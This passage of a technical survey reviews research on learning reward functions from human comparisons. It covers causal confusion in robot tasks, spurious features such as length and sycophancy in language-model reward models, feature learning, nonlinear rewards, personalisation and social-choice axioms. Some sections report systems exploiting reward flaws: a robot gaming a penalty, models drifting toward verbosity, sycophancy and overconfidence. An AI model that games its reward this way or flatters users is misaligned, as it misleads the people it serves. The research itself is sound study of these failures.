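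Missing features harmed performance even more. In one version of Feeding, the learned reward led to success 97% of the time when the network's input included every relevant feature. Without the information about the food, the rate fell to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so it hardly needed the missing information to perform the task, only to learn the reward.

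Giving the network every relevant feature was not always enough. In Itch Scratching, the network had all the low-level measurements that define a scratch, but more data and larger networks didn't lead to successful scratching. Performance rose sharply once the network also received a ready-made feature for whether the robot had scratched the spot.

Accuracy on comparisons was a poor guide to behaviour. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than networks with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. When the simulated person followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong and accuracy stayed high, but behaviour became much worse.

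Two remedies that Tien and colleagues tried also failed. One penalised the robot for straying from the training data, but the robot learned to exploit the penalty too. The other collected new comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour across 50 rounds. This failure is more surprising, since the new comparisons should have exposed the bad behaviour, but they describe the test as preliminary. Causal confusion isn't inevitable, however. In a simulated running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward learned from the largest dataset ranked the good policy above the poor one.

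### Choosing comparisons and asking for reasons

Collecting more informative comparisons may still help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied the offline case, where the program can request comparisons of recorded trajectories but can't generate new ones. They built six small grid-world tasks with misleading correlations. In three of them, an agent must carry a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. Agents that go straight to the goal and stop there end with calm water, so a program may learn to reward calm water anywhere.

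The IMPEC method selects the trajectory whose ranking would be most informative about the reward. The person answers enough questions to place that trajectory in a ranked list, and IMPEC then infers how it compares with all the others on the list. For example, if the person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, IMPEC adds "X over Z" to its data without another question.

IMPEC had a higher average return than standard preference learning on all six tasks, but each average came from only five runs. The p-values were 0.26 and 0.37 on two tasks and between 0.01 and 0.10 on the other four. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method failed six times, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The standard method needed 1,500 comparisons to match the consistency of IMPEC with a budget of 300 questions.

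Chen and colleagues note that IMPEC may be sensitive to errors in people's answers. One wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place and produce many false comparisons. Choosing questions well also cannot break a correlation that holds in every recorded trajectory. For example, if every large box in the recordings is red, no question about those recordings will separate size from colour.

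Asking people for their reasons can help a program learn which of several correlated features they care about. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, each comparison comes with a short explanation, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the explanation into a direction in the program's representation space. The method splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, and trains the program to predict the preference mainly from the first part. When the link between size and colour was reversed in the test data, the learned reward was up to 1.5 times as accurate as with other methods. The method depends on people knowing and stating their real reasons.

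### Spurious features in language-model rewards

Reward models for chatbots have similar problems. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one property at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. They then compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with those of people. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39% of the pairs of responses. On average, the exaggerated properties correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

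The training data seems to be part of the cause. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Lists may often have improved those answers, but a reward model can learn to reward the formatting itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated response was labeled as the worse one. This is the language-model equivalent of showing the robot a small red box and a large blue one. The added pairs reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

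Some of these errors are simple enough to remove from a finished reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and tried to correct their embeddings. For a reward w · h, where h is the embedding, they take a unit vector p that tracks an unwanted property and replace h with h − (p · h)p. This is the same as replacing w with w − (w · p)p, which sets the weight on p to zero.

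The correction reduced errors involving length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, with little loss of overall accuracy. It didn't work for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. On questions the reward models had originally judged correctly, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The reward models seem to represent the two kinds of agreement similarly, so no single direction separates them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead trains the reward model from the start to separate relevant from irrelevant information, and reports rewards that are much less sensitive to length and sycophancy.

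A spurious feature does the most harm when training can raise the reward by exploiting it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that responses repeating a user's wrong answer received about the same learned reward as responses that didn't, although they were clearly worse on the study's reference measure of quality. Training hardly changed how often the models followed wrong suggestions, as expected when equal rewards favor neither more nor less sycophancy. By contrast, average response length grew in one case from 218 to 847 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), and length and formatting together accounted for up to half of the reward that didn't reflect real quality.

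Removing one spurious feature can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long responses. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy did not change when they trained the model without the penalty. They argue that the pressure to score well had moved from length to confidence, since hedging takes extra words and reward models tend to give it lower scores. Shorter answers may also have contributed to the drop in accuracy by leaving the model less room to work things out.

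Lamparth and colleagues also proved a general version of the problem Tien and colleagues had found with held-out accuracy. They constructed cases with the same true reward, reward model, correction and test data, differing only in the language model that developers then train. The correction helps in some cases and does harm in others, so no score computed on the test data alone can show whether it will help, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of the responses that the model produces after training, but this can detect a shift only to features that someone has thought to measure.

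## Learning the features and dropping linearity

A robot can detect that a feature is missing by estimating β, but the estimate doesn't provide the feature. Some researchers keep the weighted sum and learn its features from people. Others replace the sum with a Gaussian process, a decision tree or a neural network, which can represent thresholds and interactions that no one listed in advance. Both approaches reduce errors caused by the form of the reward, but flexible rewards need more data, fit spurious patterns more easily and are harder to inspect.

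### Learning a feature from comparisons

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, kept four hand-written features and let a neural network compute a fifth. In their driving simulator, another car moves into the middle lane, and a person chooses between two paths for the robot car. The hand-written features cover lane position, speed, heading and collision avoidance. The reward at each moment is

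r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w₄φ₄(s) + w₅φₙₙ(s),

where φₙₙ is the output of a small network that receives the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car. The program first learns the four hand-written features' weights from comparisons. It then adjusts the network and all five weights to make the same answers more probable under the Bradley–Terry model, which pushes the network towards whatever the other features left unexplained.

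Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 70 questions for training and 30 for picking the best training runs, then 75 for testing. The fifth feature improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for every driver but one. The hand-written features already predicted that driver's answers better than anyone else's. The best paths for almost all the drivers were nearly identical with four features but differed with five. The five-feature paths stayed on the road and avoided collisions for everyone except that same driver.

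The network has about 600 parameters, and each driver gave it only 70 training answers, so overfitting is a risk. The choice of inputs also matters, because distance alone doesn't show whether the other car is ahead or behind. One driver's learned feature therefore had the same value in both cases. When Katz and colleagues added an input for whether the gap between the cars was growing, they found that this driver preferred to be in front. The learned feature also has no simple name, since it combines speed, heading and collision avoidance in one number.

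### Teaching one feature at a time

A robot that learns from comparisons has to learn both which features matter and how much each one matters. Bobu and colleagues separated the two in their work on feature learning. When β falls below a threshold, their robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature. The person does this by giving feature traces, in which they move the arm from a position where the feature is high to one where it is low. To teach closeness to the laptop, for example, the person starts with the cup directly above it and draws the cup away until the distance feels comfortable.

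The program trains a network φ to reproduce the order of the states in each trace, using the Bradley–Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards. A second term in the training objective pulls the starts of all traces towards one value and the ends towards another. The average trace in the experiments had 31 states, which make 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs, plus 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, but pairs from the same trace overlap too much to count as separate evidence. The robot then adds the learned feature to a linear reward and learns its weight from corrections or demonstrations.

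Expert users taught a real robot arm the distance to a table or laptop with as few as four traces. More complicated features, such as one that penalised passing between two objects, needed more traces. Bobu and colleagues then compared their method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. With one feature missing, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward than the network's were at every amount of data, measured over 10,000 arm positions. They did not compare their method with a linear reward that lacked the feature.

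Novices had mixed results. Twelve people with technical backgrounds dragged a simulated arm with a cursor and gave ten traces per feature. A reward with one novice-taught feature beat the network, even though the network had expert demonstrations from the physical robot. When novices had taught every feature, the difference was not significant. Bobu and colleagues partly blame the awkward simulator. They had also told participants which feature to teach, and they expect an abstract feature such as comfort to be harder to teach.

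The method also still required some feature design. Spurious correlations made training difficult when the network received both positions and orientations, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. They therefore had to know which mattered for each feature.

How much a taught feature matters can also depend on context, as with the lid on the coffee cup. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) addresses this by asking people about one feature across contexts, such as how far a robot holding a sharper or blunter utensil should stay from a person. The calibrated features matched participants' preferences significantly better than the original ones. For distance from a person, six of the twelve participants shared a general pattern and the other six described five different ones, so a single interaction term written for everyone would have been wrong for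 half of them.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Used as a prior on rewards, it assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards, without requiring the reward to be linear in those features. A common choice sets the correlation between the rewards at two feature lists to exp(−θ × squared distance), where θ controls how quickly the correlation falls as the lists get further apart.

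Suppose the feature is the cup's distance from the laptop in units of 10 cm, and θ = 1. The correlation between the rewards at 20 and 30 cm is then e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and between those at 20 and 50 cm it is e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001. An answer about 20 cm therefore changes the robot's belief about 30 cm but hardly affects its belief about 50 cm. The robot can learn that extra distance stops mattering at 30 cm, but it needs answers from across the whole range. With a linear reward, it would extrapolate from a single comparison.

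In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) had ten people teach a robot a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know where the targets were, and its only features were the speed and angle of the shot. A linear reward in speed and angle is always highest at the edge of the robot's range, so it can never favour a target in the middle. A linear reward would have worked if the features had included the distance to each target, but someone would have had to supply those distances.

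Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods. They then rated the shot that each learned reward favoured, from 1 to 9.

| Reward model | Questions | Accuracy on test questions | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Chosen for information | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Chosen for information | 62% | 3.4 |

The accuracy figures come from only five test questions per person. Still, the Gaussian process predicted answers no better than the linear reward when its questions were chosen at random, so flexibility alone didn't seem to be enough with so little data. In simulations with up to 200 questions, the Gaussian process did better when the true reward was quadratic. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up.

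The method still needs a short list of features, and Bıyık and colleagues considered it unrealistic to use whole trajectories as input instead.

### Decision trees

A decision tree uses yes/no questions, such as whether the cup is moving, to sort situations into groups called leaves, and gives every situation in a leaf the same reward. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) first use the Bradley–Terry model to give each whole trajectory a score. A leaf's reward is the average score per step of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by how many steps each spends there. The program keeps adding the question that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong, then removes questions that contribute little.

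This can solve the lid problem without anyone supplying L × M. Suppose each trajectory is a single step, scored +1 for the right lid position and −1 for the wrong one, and 80% of the comparisons are about moving while the rest are about pouring. Splitting on movement alone doesn't help, because the two options in a comparison either both involve moving or both involve pouring. Splitting on the lid gives "lid on" an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and "lid off" an average of −0.6, which gets only the moving comparisons right. Splitting "lid on" by movement then gives +1 for moving and −1 for pouring. "Lid off" stays at −0.6, which is now higher than "lid on" during pouring, so three leaves reproduce every answer.

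Bewley and colleagues tested trees and neural networks on three simulated aircraft tasks, using 1,000 error-free simulated comparisons among 200 trajectories. The table gives the median performance loss over ten runs. A loss of 0 means the agent did as well as one with direct access to the true reward, and 1 means it did as badly as a random agent.

| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft | 0.000 | 0.120 |
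| Chase a turning aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

Trees did worst on the following task, where the true reward is a simple linear function. This makes sense because a tree has to approximate a steady slope with flat steps. A linear model could have represented that reward exactly, but the experiment didn't include one, so it doesn't show how much trees gain over linear models on the other two tasks. Neither trees nor networks performed much worse until about 20% of the labels were wrong.

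The main advantage of trees is that people can read them. The best tree for the chase task had 17 leaves, and one of its rules gave a low reward below an altitude of 50, which was the true threshold. The agent broke this limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The tree's mistakes were visible too. It had no rule near the ideal following distance of 20, it used some features that weren't in the true reward, and one leaf got its high reward from a single time step. Bewley and colleagues could trace that leaf back to the trajectory it came from. However, they knew the true reward, while an engineer working with real people would have to judge from experience whether a rule looked wrong.

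### Neural networks without given features

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) dropped the feature list. Its reward is the average output of three neural networks that receive the robot's state, including the positions of objects. To learn from a demonstration, the program generates smoothly distorted copies of it and trains the networks to score the original higher. To learn from a correction, it trains them to score the correction higher than both the robot's original movement and distorted copies of the correction. The networks learn from comparisons in the usual way. The program can also find pairs of trajectories on which the three networks disagree and ask the person about them.

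The distorted copies replace the huge set of trajectories in the Boltzmann denominator. Using them assumes that the person's movement was better than small variations on it. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that this assumption fails when people make consistent errors. For example, someone who can't reach across the table will always stop short of the goal.

They compared the networks with a linear method and with Bobu and colleagues' feature traces. Ten simulated people taught a real arm three tasks: moving close to a table, avoiding a laptop and keeping a cup upright. Each method received one demonstration and 19 corrections, and the feature-trace method also received ten traces for each missing feature. The results table compares the networks' final performance with that of the other two methods.

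| Features given to the robot | Table | Laptop | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No significant difference | Similar to linear, worse than traces | Worse than both |
| One missing | Similar to linear, better than traces | Better than both | Better than both |
| None | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

A larger simulation with 500 people showed the same pattern. Each simulated person gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. The linear method of Bıyık, Losey and colleagues beat the networks when it had all three features. When one was missing, it got worse as more answers came in, because it fit them using only the two features it had.

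Mehta and Losey's results seem to conflict with Bobu and colleagues' finding that feature traces beat a neural network. The networks were trained differently, but the choice of measure may also contribute. Mehta and Losey measured how good the robot's final path was, while Bobu and colleagues mainly measured how accurate the reward was across all the positions the arm could reach, many of them far from the training data. A network can learn a reward that produces a good path for the task it was taught but is inaccurate elsewhere.

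Mehta and Losey also ran a study with 15 real people, each of whom taught one of three tasks using six interactions per method. Their method had a significantly lower loss than two of the three alternatives on every task, and a significantly lower loss than all three on the task of staying away from the user. None of the alternatives used a linear reward, so the only evidence that their method outperforms linear rewards comes from simulated people.

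### What a linear last layer restores

A neural reward, like the reward models used in RLHF, is usually linear in its embedding h, with the form w · h(ξ). The layers that compute h can build the interactions a designer left out. In the lid example, one unit can compute a = max(0, L + M − 1), which is 1 only when the lid is on and the cup is moving, and another can pass on b = L. The final layer then computes 2a − b, which equals −L + 2LM. The reward is linear in a and b but not in L and M. The argument that rich enough features make any reward linear still applies, but training has to find those features.

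If developers freeze the earlier layers, they recover much of what made linear rewards convenient. Fitting w to comparisons again can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, and a few answers may be enough if w is short. Question-selection methods that divide the space of possible weights also work again. Shi and Knox note that the geometry behind their method makes sense only for linear rewards. But these guarantees don't hold while the earlier layers are training, because the reward isn't linear in those layers' parameters.

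Freezing the layers doesn't make the weights readable. A designer can interpret a weight of −2 on crossing a laptop, but usually can't interpret a weight on one coordinate of an embedding, because the weight depends on which coordinates the network learned. If the network stores a and b, for example, a reward might be 2a − b. If it stores a + b and a − b instead, the same reward is 0.5(a + b) + 1.5(a − b), and both weights are positive.

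A frozen embedding can also be incomplete. If it gives two situations the same feature values, they get the same reward for every w. The final layer can also use any spurious pattern the embedding learned in training. In robotics, Merker and colleagues allow the features of their linear reward to be hand-written, learned or extracted by a language model from a task description, but they assume the robot already has the candidate set.

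### Shared features for individual users

The split between learned features and a short list of weights is especially useful when a language model has many users. Developers can learn the features from everyone's comparisons and give each user separate weights:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response and u the user. One feature might track conciseness and another formality, though nothing guarantees that learned features will have such clear meanings.

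Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train the features on comparisons labelled with anonymous rater identifiers. For a new user they freeze the features and fit only the weights, a simple classification problem that needs only a few answers. In their language-model experiments, the method's advantage over a single shared reward grew with the number of raters and with how much their preferences varied. The method also compared favourably with other ways of personalising a reward model.

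They also derived a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. If m raters each answer n questions, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and equals

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))], with g = ln(2/δ).

V₁ is the average variance of the error within a rater's answers, and V₂ is the variance of the average error between raters. Asking the same raters more questions reduces only the V₁ term. Suppose V₁ = 0.04, V₂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and developers can afford 1,000 comparisons. With ten raters answering 100 questions each, the bound is 0.27. With 1,000 raters answering one question each, it is 0.02. Barreto and colleagues conclude that developers should recruit as many raters as they can. However, this bound applies to a model chosen in advance. Developers can learn very little about a rater's own weights from a single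 answer, so they probably need several answers from each person.

*LoRe* (2025) uses a similar structure, with a small set of shared basis rewards as the features. Developers can build them by retraining only the final layer of an existing reward model, or by adapting the earlier layers as well. *LoRe* normalises each user's weights, so the user's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards. This helps when there are only a few answers, but it limits what the model can express. If every basis reward scores a formal response above an informal one, no user's weights can reverse that order, so representing users with opposite tastes requires basis rewards that rank the responses in opposite orders.

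*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) chooses which questions to ask each new user based on the uncertainty about that user's weights. It suggests choosing the number of basis rewards by looking at the eigenvalues of the preference data, which show how much variation each additional dimension captures. In its experiments, performance levelled off at about the point where the eigenvalues did. For some users, the method may find no direction in which a personalised response beats the standard one.

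*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) adds BWᵢ to the reward model's parameters for user i, where all users share the matrix B and each has a separate matrix Wᵢ. This can capture more of the differences between users than a short list of weights for each user, but it requires learning more parameters per user.

When a user has given few answers, even a short list of estimated weights can be badly wrong. Suppose a user compares three pairs of responses that differ only in length and picks the shorter one each time. If the weights must be non-negative and add to one, the best fit puts all the weight on conciseness, although the user may care about formality just as much. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for relying on single estimates like this and for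 fitting each user in isolation. Its method tracks the uncertainty in each user's weights and draws on patterns shared with other users.

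## Fitting one linear reward to people who disagree

When each user has separate weights, developers don't have to settle disagreements between users. But they often train one reward model on everyone's comparisons, and that model has to combine conflicting preferences. Even if every person's own reward is linear in the features, a single linear reward fitted in the usual way can contradict a preference that everyone shares.

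Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) using social choice theory, which studies how groups combine individual preferences, for example by voting. They call their model linear social choice.

### Two requirements for a shared reward

In linear social choice, each person ranks a fixed set of responses by a linear reward with their own weights. The program is given the features of every response and everyone's complete ranking, and has to return one weight vector w for the whole group. Nobody makes mistakes and no data are missing, so any failure comes from how the program combines the rankings.

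Ge and colleagues ask whether the resulting reward meets two requirements:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers x to y, the reward ranks x above y.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, the program returns that ranking.

The second requirement mentions linear rewards because there are many rankings that no linear reward can produce. If three responses score 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order, but not in any of the other four orders.

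The usual fit chooses the w that minimises

Σ n(x ≻ y) × ℓ(w · φ(y) − w · φ(x)),

where n(x ≻ y) is the number of people who prefer x to y, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The loss function ℓ sets the penalty for giving y too high a reward relative to x. With ℓ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), this is the Bradley–Terry fit. It treats a 60–40 split between people with firm opinions exactly like one person who picks the same response 60% of the time.

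### How the fit reverses a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues start with three responses whose features are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Suppose the first feature measures detail and the second measures sourcing, both relative to c. Three people rank the responses a, b, c, and two people rank them c, b, a.

People split three to two on every pair, so the best reward difference for any one pair alone would be ln(3/2), or 0.41. But the difference between a and c has to equal the sum of the other two. The best compromise is for the reward to rise by 0.27 from c to b and by another 0.27 from b to a. Going from c to b adds one unit of detail and one of sourcing, while going from b to a adds only one unit of detail. The two increases can be equal only if sourcing has zero weight, so the fitted weights are 0.27 for detail and 0 for sourcing.

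So far, the fit agrees with the majority on all three pairs. Ge and colleagues then add a near-duplicate of each response. In the version below, a′ and b′ are slightly less detailed than a and b, while c′ is slightly less detailed than c but slightly better sourced. The three people in the majority have weights (1, 4), so they care a great deal about sourcing. The other two have weights (−1, 0), so they want less detail and don't care about sourcing.

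| Response | Features | Reward for the three | Reward for the two | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

All five people prefer c′ to c, the majority for its sourcing and the minority for its brevity. But the Bradley–Terry fit, with weights of about (0.22, 0.09), ranks c′ below c. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because a linear reward can produce the majority's ranking, but the fit doesn't return it.

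Correctly ranking c′ above c improves the fit only slightly, because their features are so similar that any moderate weights predict a split close to 50–50. Only very large weights could predict that everyone prefers c′, and those would fit the disputed pairs badly.

The reversed gap is tiny, but the fitted weights also apply to responses that nobody has compared. Everyone would prefer a response with features (−2, 1) to c, by two units of their own reward. The fitted reward is −0.35 for that response and 0 for c, so it ranks c higher.

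Ge and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 generalises the example to every loss function that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, provided that some value of the loss is lower than ℓ(0). These include the Bradley–Terry, hinge and exponential losses. For each such loss, there are responses and people for which the best linear fit violates both requirements.

The main step of the proof is a continuity argument. If the duplicates coincided with the originals, the loss would be four times the three-response loss plus a constant, so the best weights would be the same. Moving the duplicates a very short distance changes the best weights only slightly, which isn't enough to put c′ above c. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but correcting it establishes the theorem.

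### The same fit without linearity

To see how much of the problem comes from linearity, suppose the program can assign any reward to each response. Bradley–Terry then ranks responses by their Borda count, a score used in voting. If the program compares all pairs equally often, a response's Borda count is the average number of other responses that a person ranks below it.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, so for every response y,

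Σ P(y ≻ z) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))),

where both sums run over the other responses z and P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to z. The left side is the Borda count of y. If one response has a higher reward than another, its predicted chance of beating any given opponent is also higher, so the rewards and the Borda counts must give the same order. The identity goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in a theorem that *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces.

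If everyone prefers c′ to c, then c′ always has the higher Borda count, because anyone who ranks c above a third response also ranks c′ above it, and c′ also beats c. In the example, c′ has a Borda count of 2.6 and c has 1.6. Fitting an unrestricted reward to the same people's comparisons with the same loss function therefore satisfies Pareto optimality, so the earlier violation came from requiring the reward to be linear.

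Some failures have causes other than linearity. The Borda count of b′ is only 2.4, so the unrestricted fit ranks c′ above b′, although three of the five people prefer b′. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over ones with narrow majority support. Whether this is a flaw depends on how much weight a minority should have.

The linear restriction also does no harm when there are few responses. With two features, a linear reward can produce any reward differences between a, b and c, so the linear and unrestricted fits agree. More generally, a linear reward can be found for any ranking if the number of responses exceeds the number of features by at most one and the responses have no special alignment, such as three on a line. But language models can generate far more responses than a reward model has features.

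### Rules that use majorities

One possible remedy is to fit the reward only to the majority preference on each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent alignment projects already do something like this, taking a majority vote on each comparison before fitting. Ge and colleagues show that a linear fit to majority preferences satisfies pairwise majority consistency for essentially any sensible loss, but they also prove that every linear rule that uses only majorities violates Pareto optimality in some cases.

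Ge and colleagues' counterexample has nine responses and four features. One response, x, scores 1/5 on every feature, and each of the others scores 1 or −1 on a single feature and 0 on the rest. A linear reward can never rank x first, because x's reward is one-fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always smaller than the largest weight in absolute value. Suppose a majority prefers x to each of the others. The rule still has to rank some response above x, and for any response it picks, there are five people with the same majority preferences who all prefer x to that response. A rule that uses only majority preferences can't detect this unanimity.

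They therefore designed a rule that also uses unanimous preferences, called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it picks the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward could rank there while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous preference. In the example with five people, it returns the majority's ranking, with c′ above c.

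This rule satisfies both requirements. It also ranks a response first whenever a majority of people do, and the winning response stays first if someone moves it up their ranking. Computing the ranking requires solving a number of small linear programs that grows with the square of the number of responses.

The rule has several limits. It can give two groups the same ranking separately but a different one when they are combined. It also requires at least approximate information about which preferences are unanimous and which option the majority prefers in each pair, but real datasets contain only a few comparisons per person. And if no linear reward respects every unanimous preference, the rule can't fill even the first position in the ranking. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each person's ranking is linear, but Nasipuri and colleagues object that nobody can check that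 assumption without collecting complete rankings.

The rule also doesn't determine a single reward, because many weight vectors can produce the same ranking of known responses but rank new ones differently. Ge and colleagues present their results as a framework for comparing methods and didn't set out to outperform existing ones.

### Richer rewards and better-spread comparisons

Developers would probably rather change the reward or the data than stop minimising a loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) analysed both options mathematically in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*.

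They found that a richer reward doesn't guarantee either requirement. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree d, they construct d(d + 1) + 2 responses on which the fit violates both. That is four responses for a linear reward, eight for a quadratic one and 112 for degree ten. They prove a similar result about Pareto optimality for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and transformers over a frozen embedding. The counterexamples get larger as the reward becomes more flexible, so a violation that is easy to produce with a linear reward may need an unusual arrangement of many responses with a large network.

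Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. They describe the total size of the weights as a budget. Disagreement keeps this budget small, and it goes to directions that are common in the data or have long differences. In the example, the difference between c′ and c is short, and no other comparison shares its direction.

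A program that fixes or caps the length of w can cause a violation even when it learns from one person. Suppose a person who never errs has weights (0.5, 1) and ranks a = (1, 0) first, c = (−0.01, 0.01) second and b = (0, 0) last. If the program must use weights of length 1, it gains most by separating a from the other two, so it chooses weights close to (1, 0) and ranks b above c.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality if at least two people have different preferences and the comparisons all have the same length and cover all directions uniformly. With such data, and with the length of w fixed, each person's loss depends only on the angle between w and their own weights. If w contradicts a unanimous preference, turning it towards that preference brings it closer to everyone's weights and lowers everyone's loss.

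Both conditions matter, since uniform directions with unequal lengths can still lead to a violation. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the data or collecting more. The theorem applies to an infinite, perfectly even set of comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough in practice.

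Pairwise majority consistency fails even with these ideal data, but they doubt that it is always desirable. If 51% of people have one set of weights and 49% have another, the criterion requires the program to adopt the first set outright. If 2% of people switched sides, the program would have to adopt the second set instead. A developer might reasonably prefer a compromise between the two.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) argues that richer features can make it harder to combine preferences. It divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. Embedding loss comes from features that can't distinguish responses people value differently. Agreement cost comes from group preferences that no single reward can reproduce, such as cycles in which most people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

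For example, let x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1) and z = (1, 1), and suppose each preference in the cycle has two-thirds support. If the reward uses only the first feature, x and z get the same reward, so the model wrongly predicts an even split between them. With both features, the model can distinguish all three responses, but it still can't fit the preferences perfectly. That would require a reward difference of ln 2 at each step of the cycle, and the differences around a cycle must sum to zero.

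Dong and colleagues tested embeddings with different numbers of dimensions on synthetic data and on people's ratings of jokes and sushi. As they added dimensions, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. If a larger embedding keeps every distinction the smaller one made, a reward can ignore the new distinctions and do at least as well as before. The later increase in total loss therefore probably comes from how the rewards were fitted, rather than from a limit on what they can achieve with extra features. Agreement cost also concerns cycles rather than unanimity, and unanimity becomes easier to respect as the reward becomes less restricted.

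### How often violations happen

The responses in Theorem 3.1 are specially arranged, and the example depends on their positions. If the near-duplicates are three times as far from the originals, with c′ at (−0.3, 0.15), the Bradley–Terry fit correctly ranks c′ above c. Perfect agreement is also rare in large groups.

Near-duplicates are common in language-model data because models often give the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues treat this as a separate problem for Bradley–Terry, since adding paraphrases of one answer can change the rewards of the others even when rewards are unrestricted. Hollender and Kraiczy add that the "people" could be a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which would conflict less often than the views of a large group of raters.

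Nasipuri and colleagues measured violations in real data and developed an alternative to Bradley–Terry that works when no linear reward satisfies the requirements. Their method gives each response c an adjustment s(c), so that its reward is w · φ(c) + s(c), and uses a linear program to find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies every unanimous and majority preference. If the majority preferences contain cycles, the program drops enough of them to break the cycles, but never drops a unanimous preference.

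The adjustments exist only for responses in the data, so a deployed model must rely on w alone, and w may still violate the requirements. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty for preferences that w gets wrong without the adjustments.

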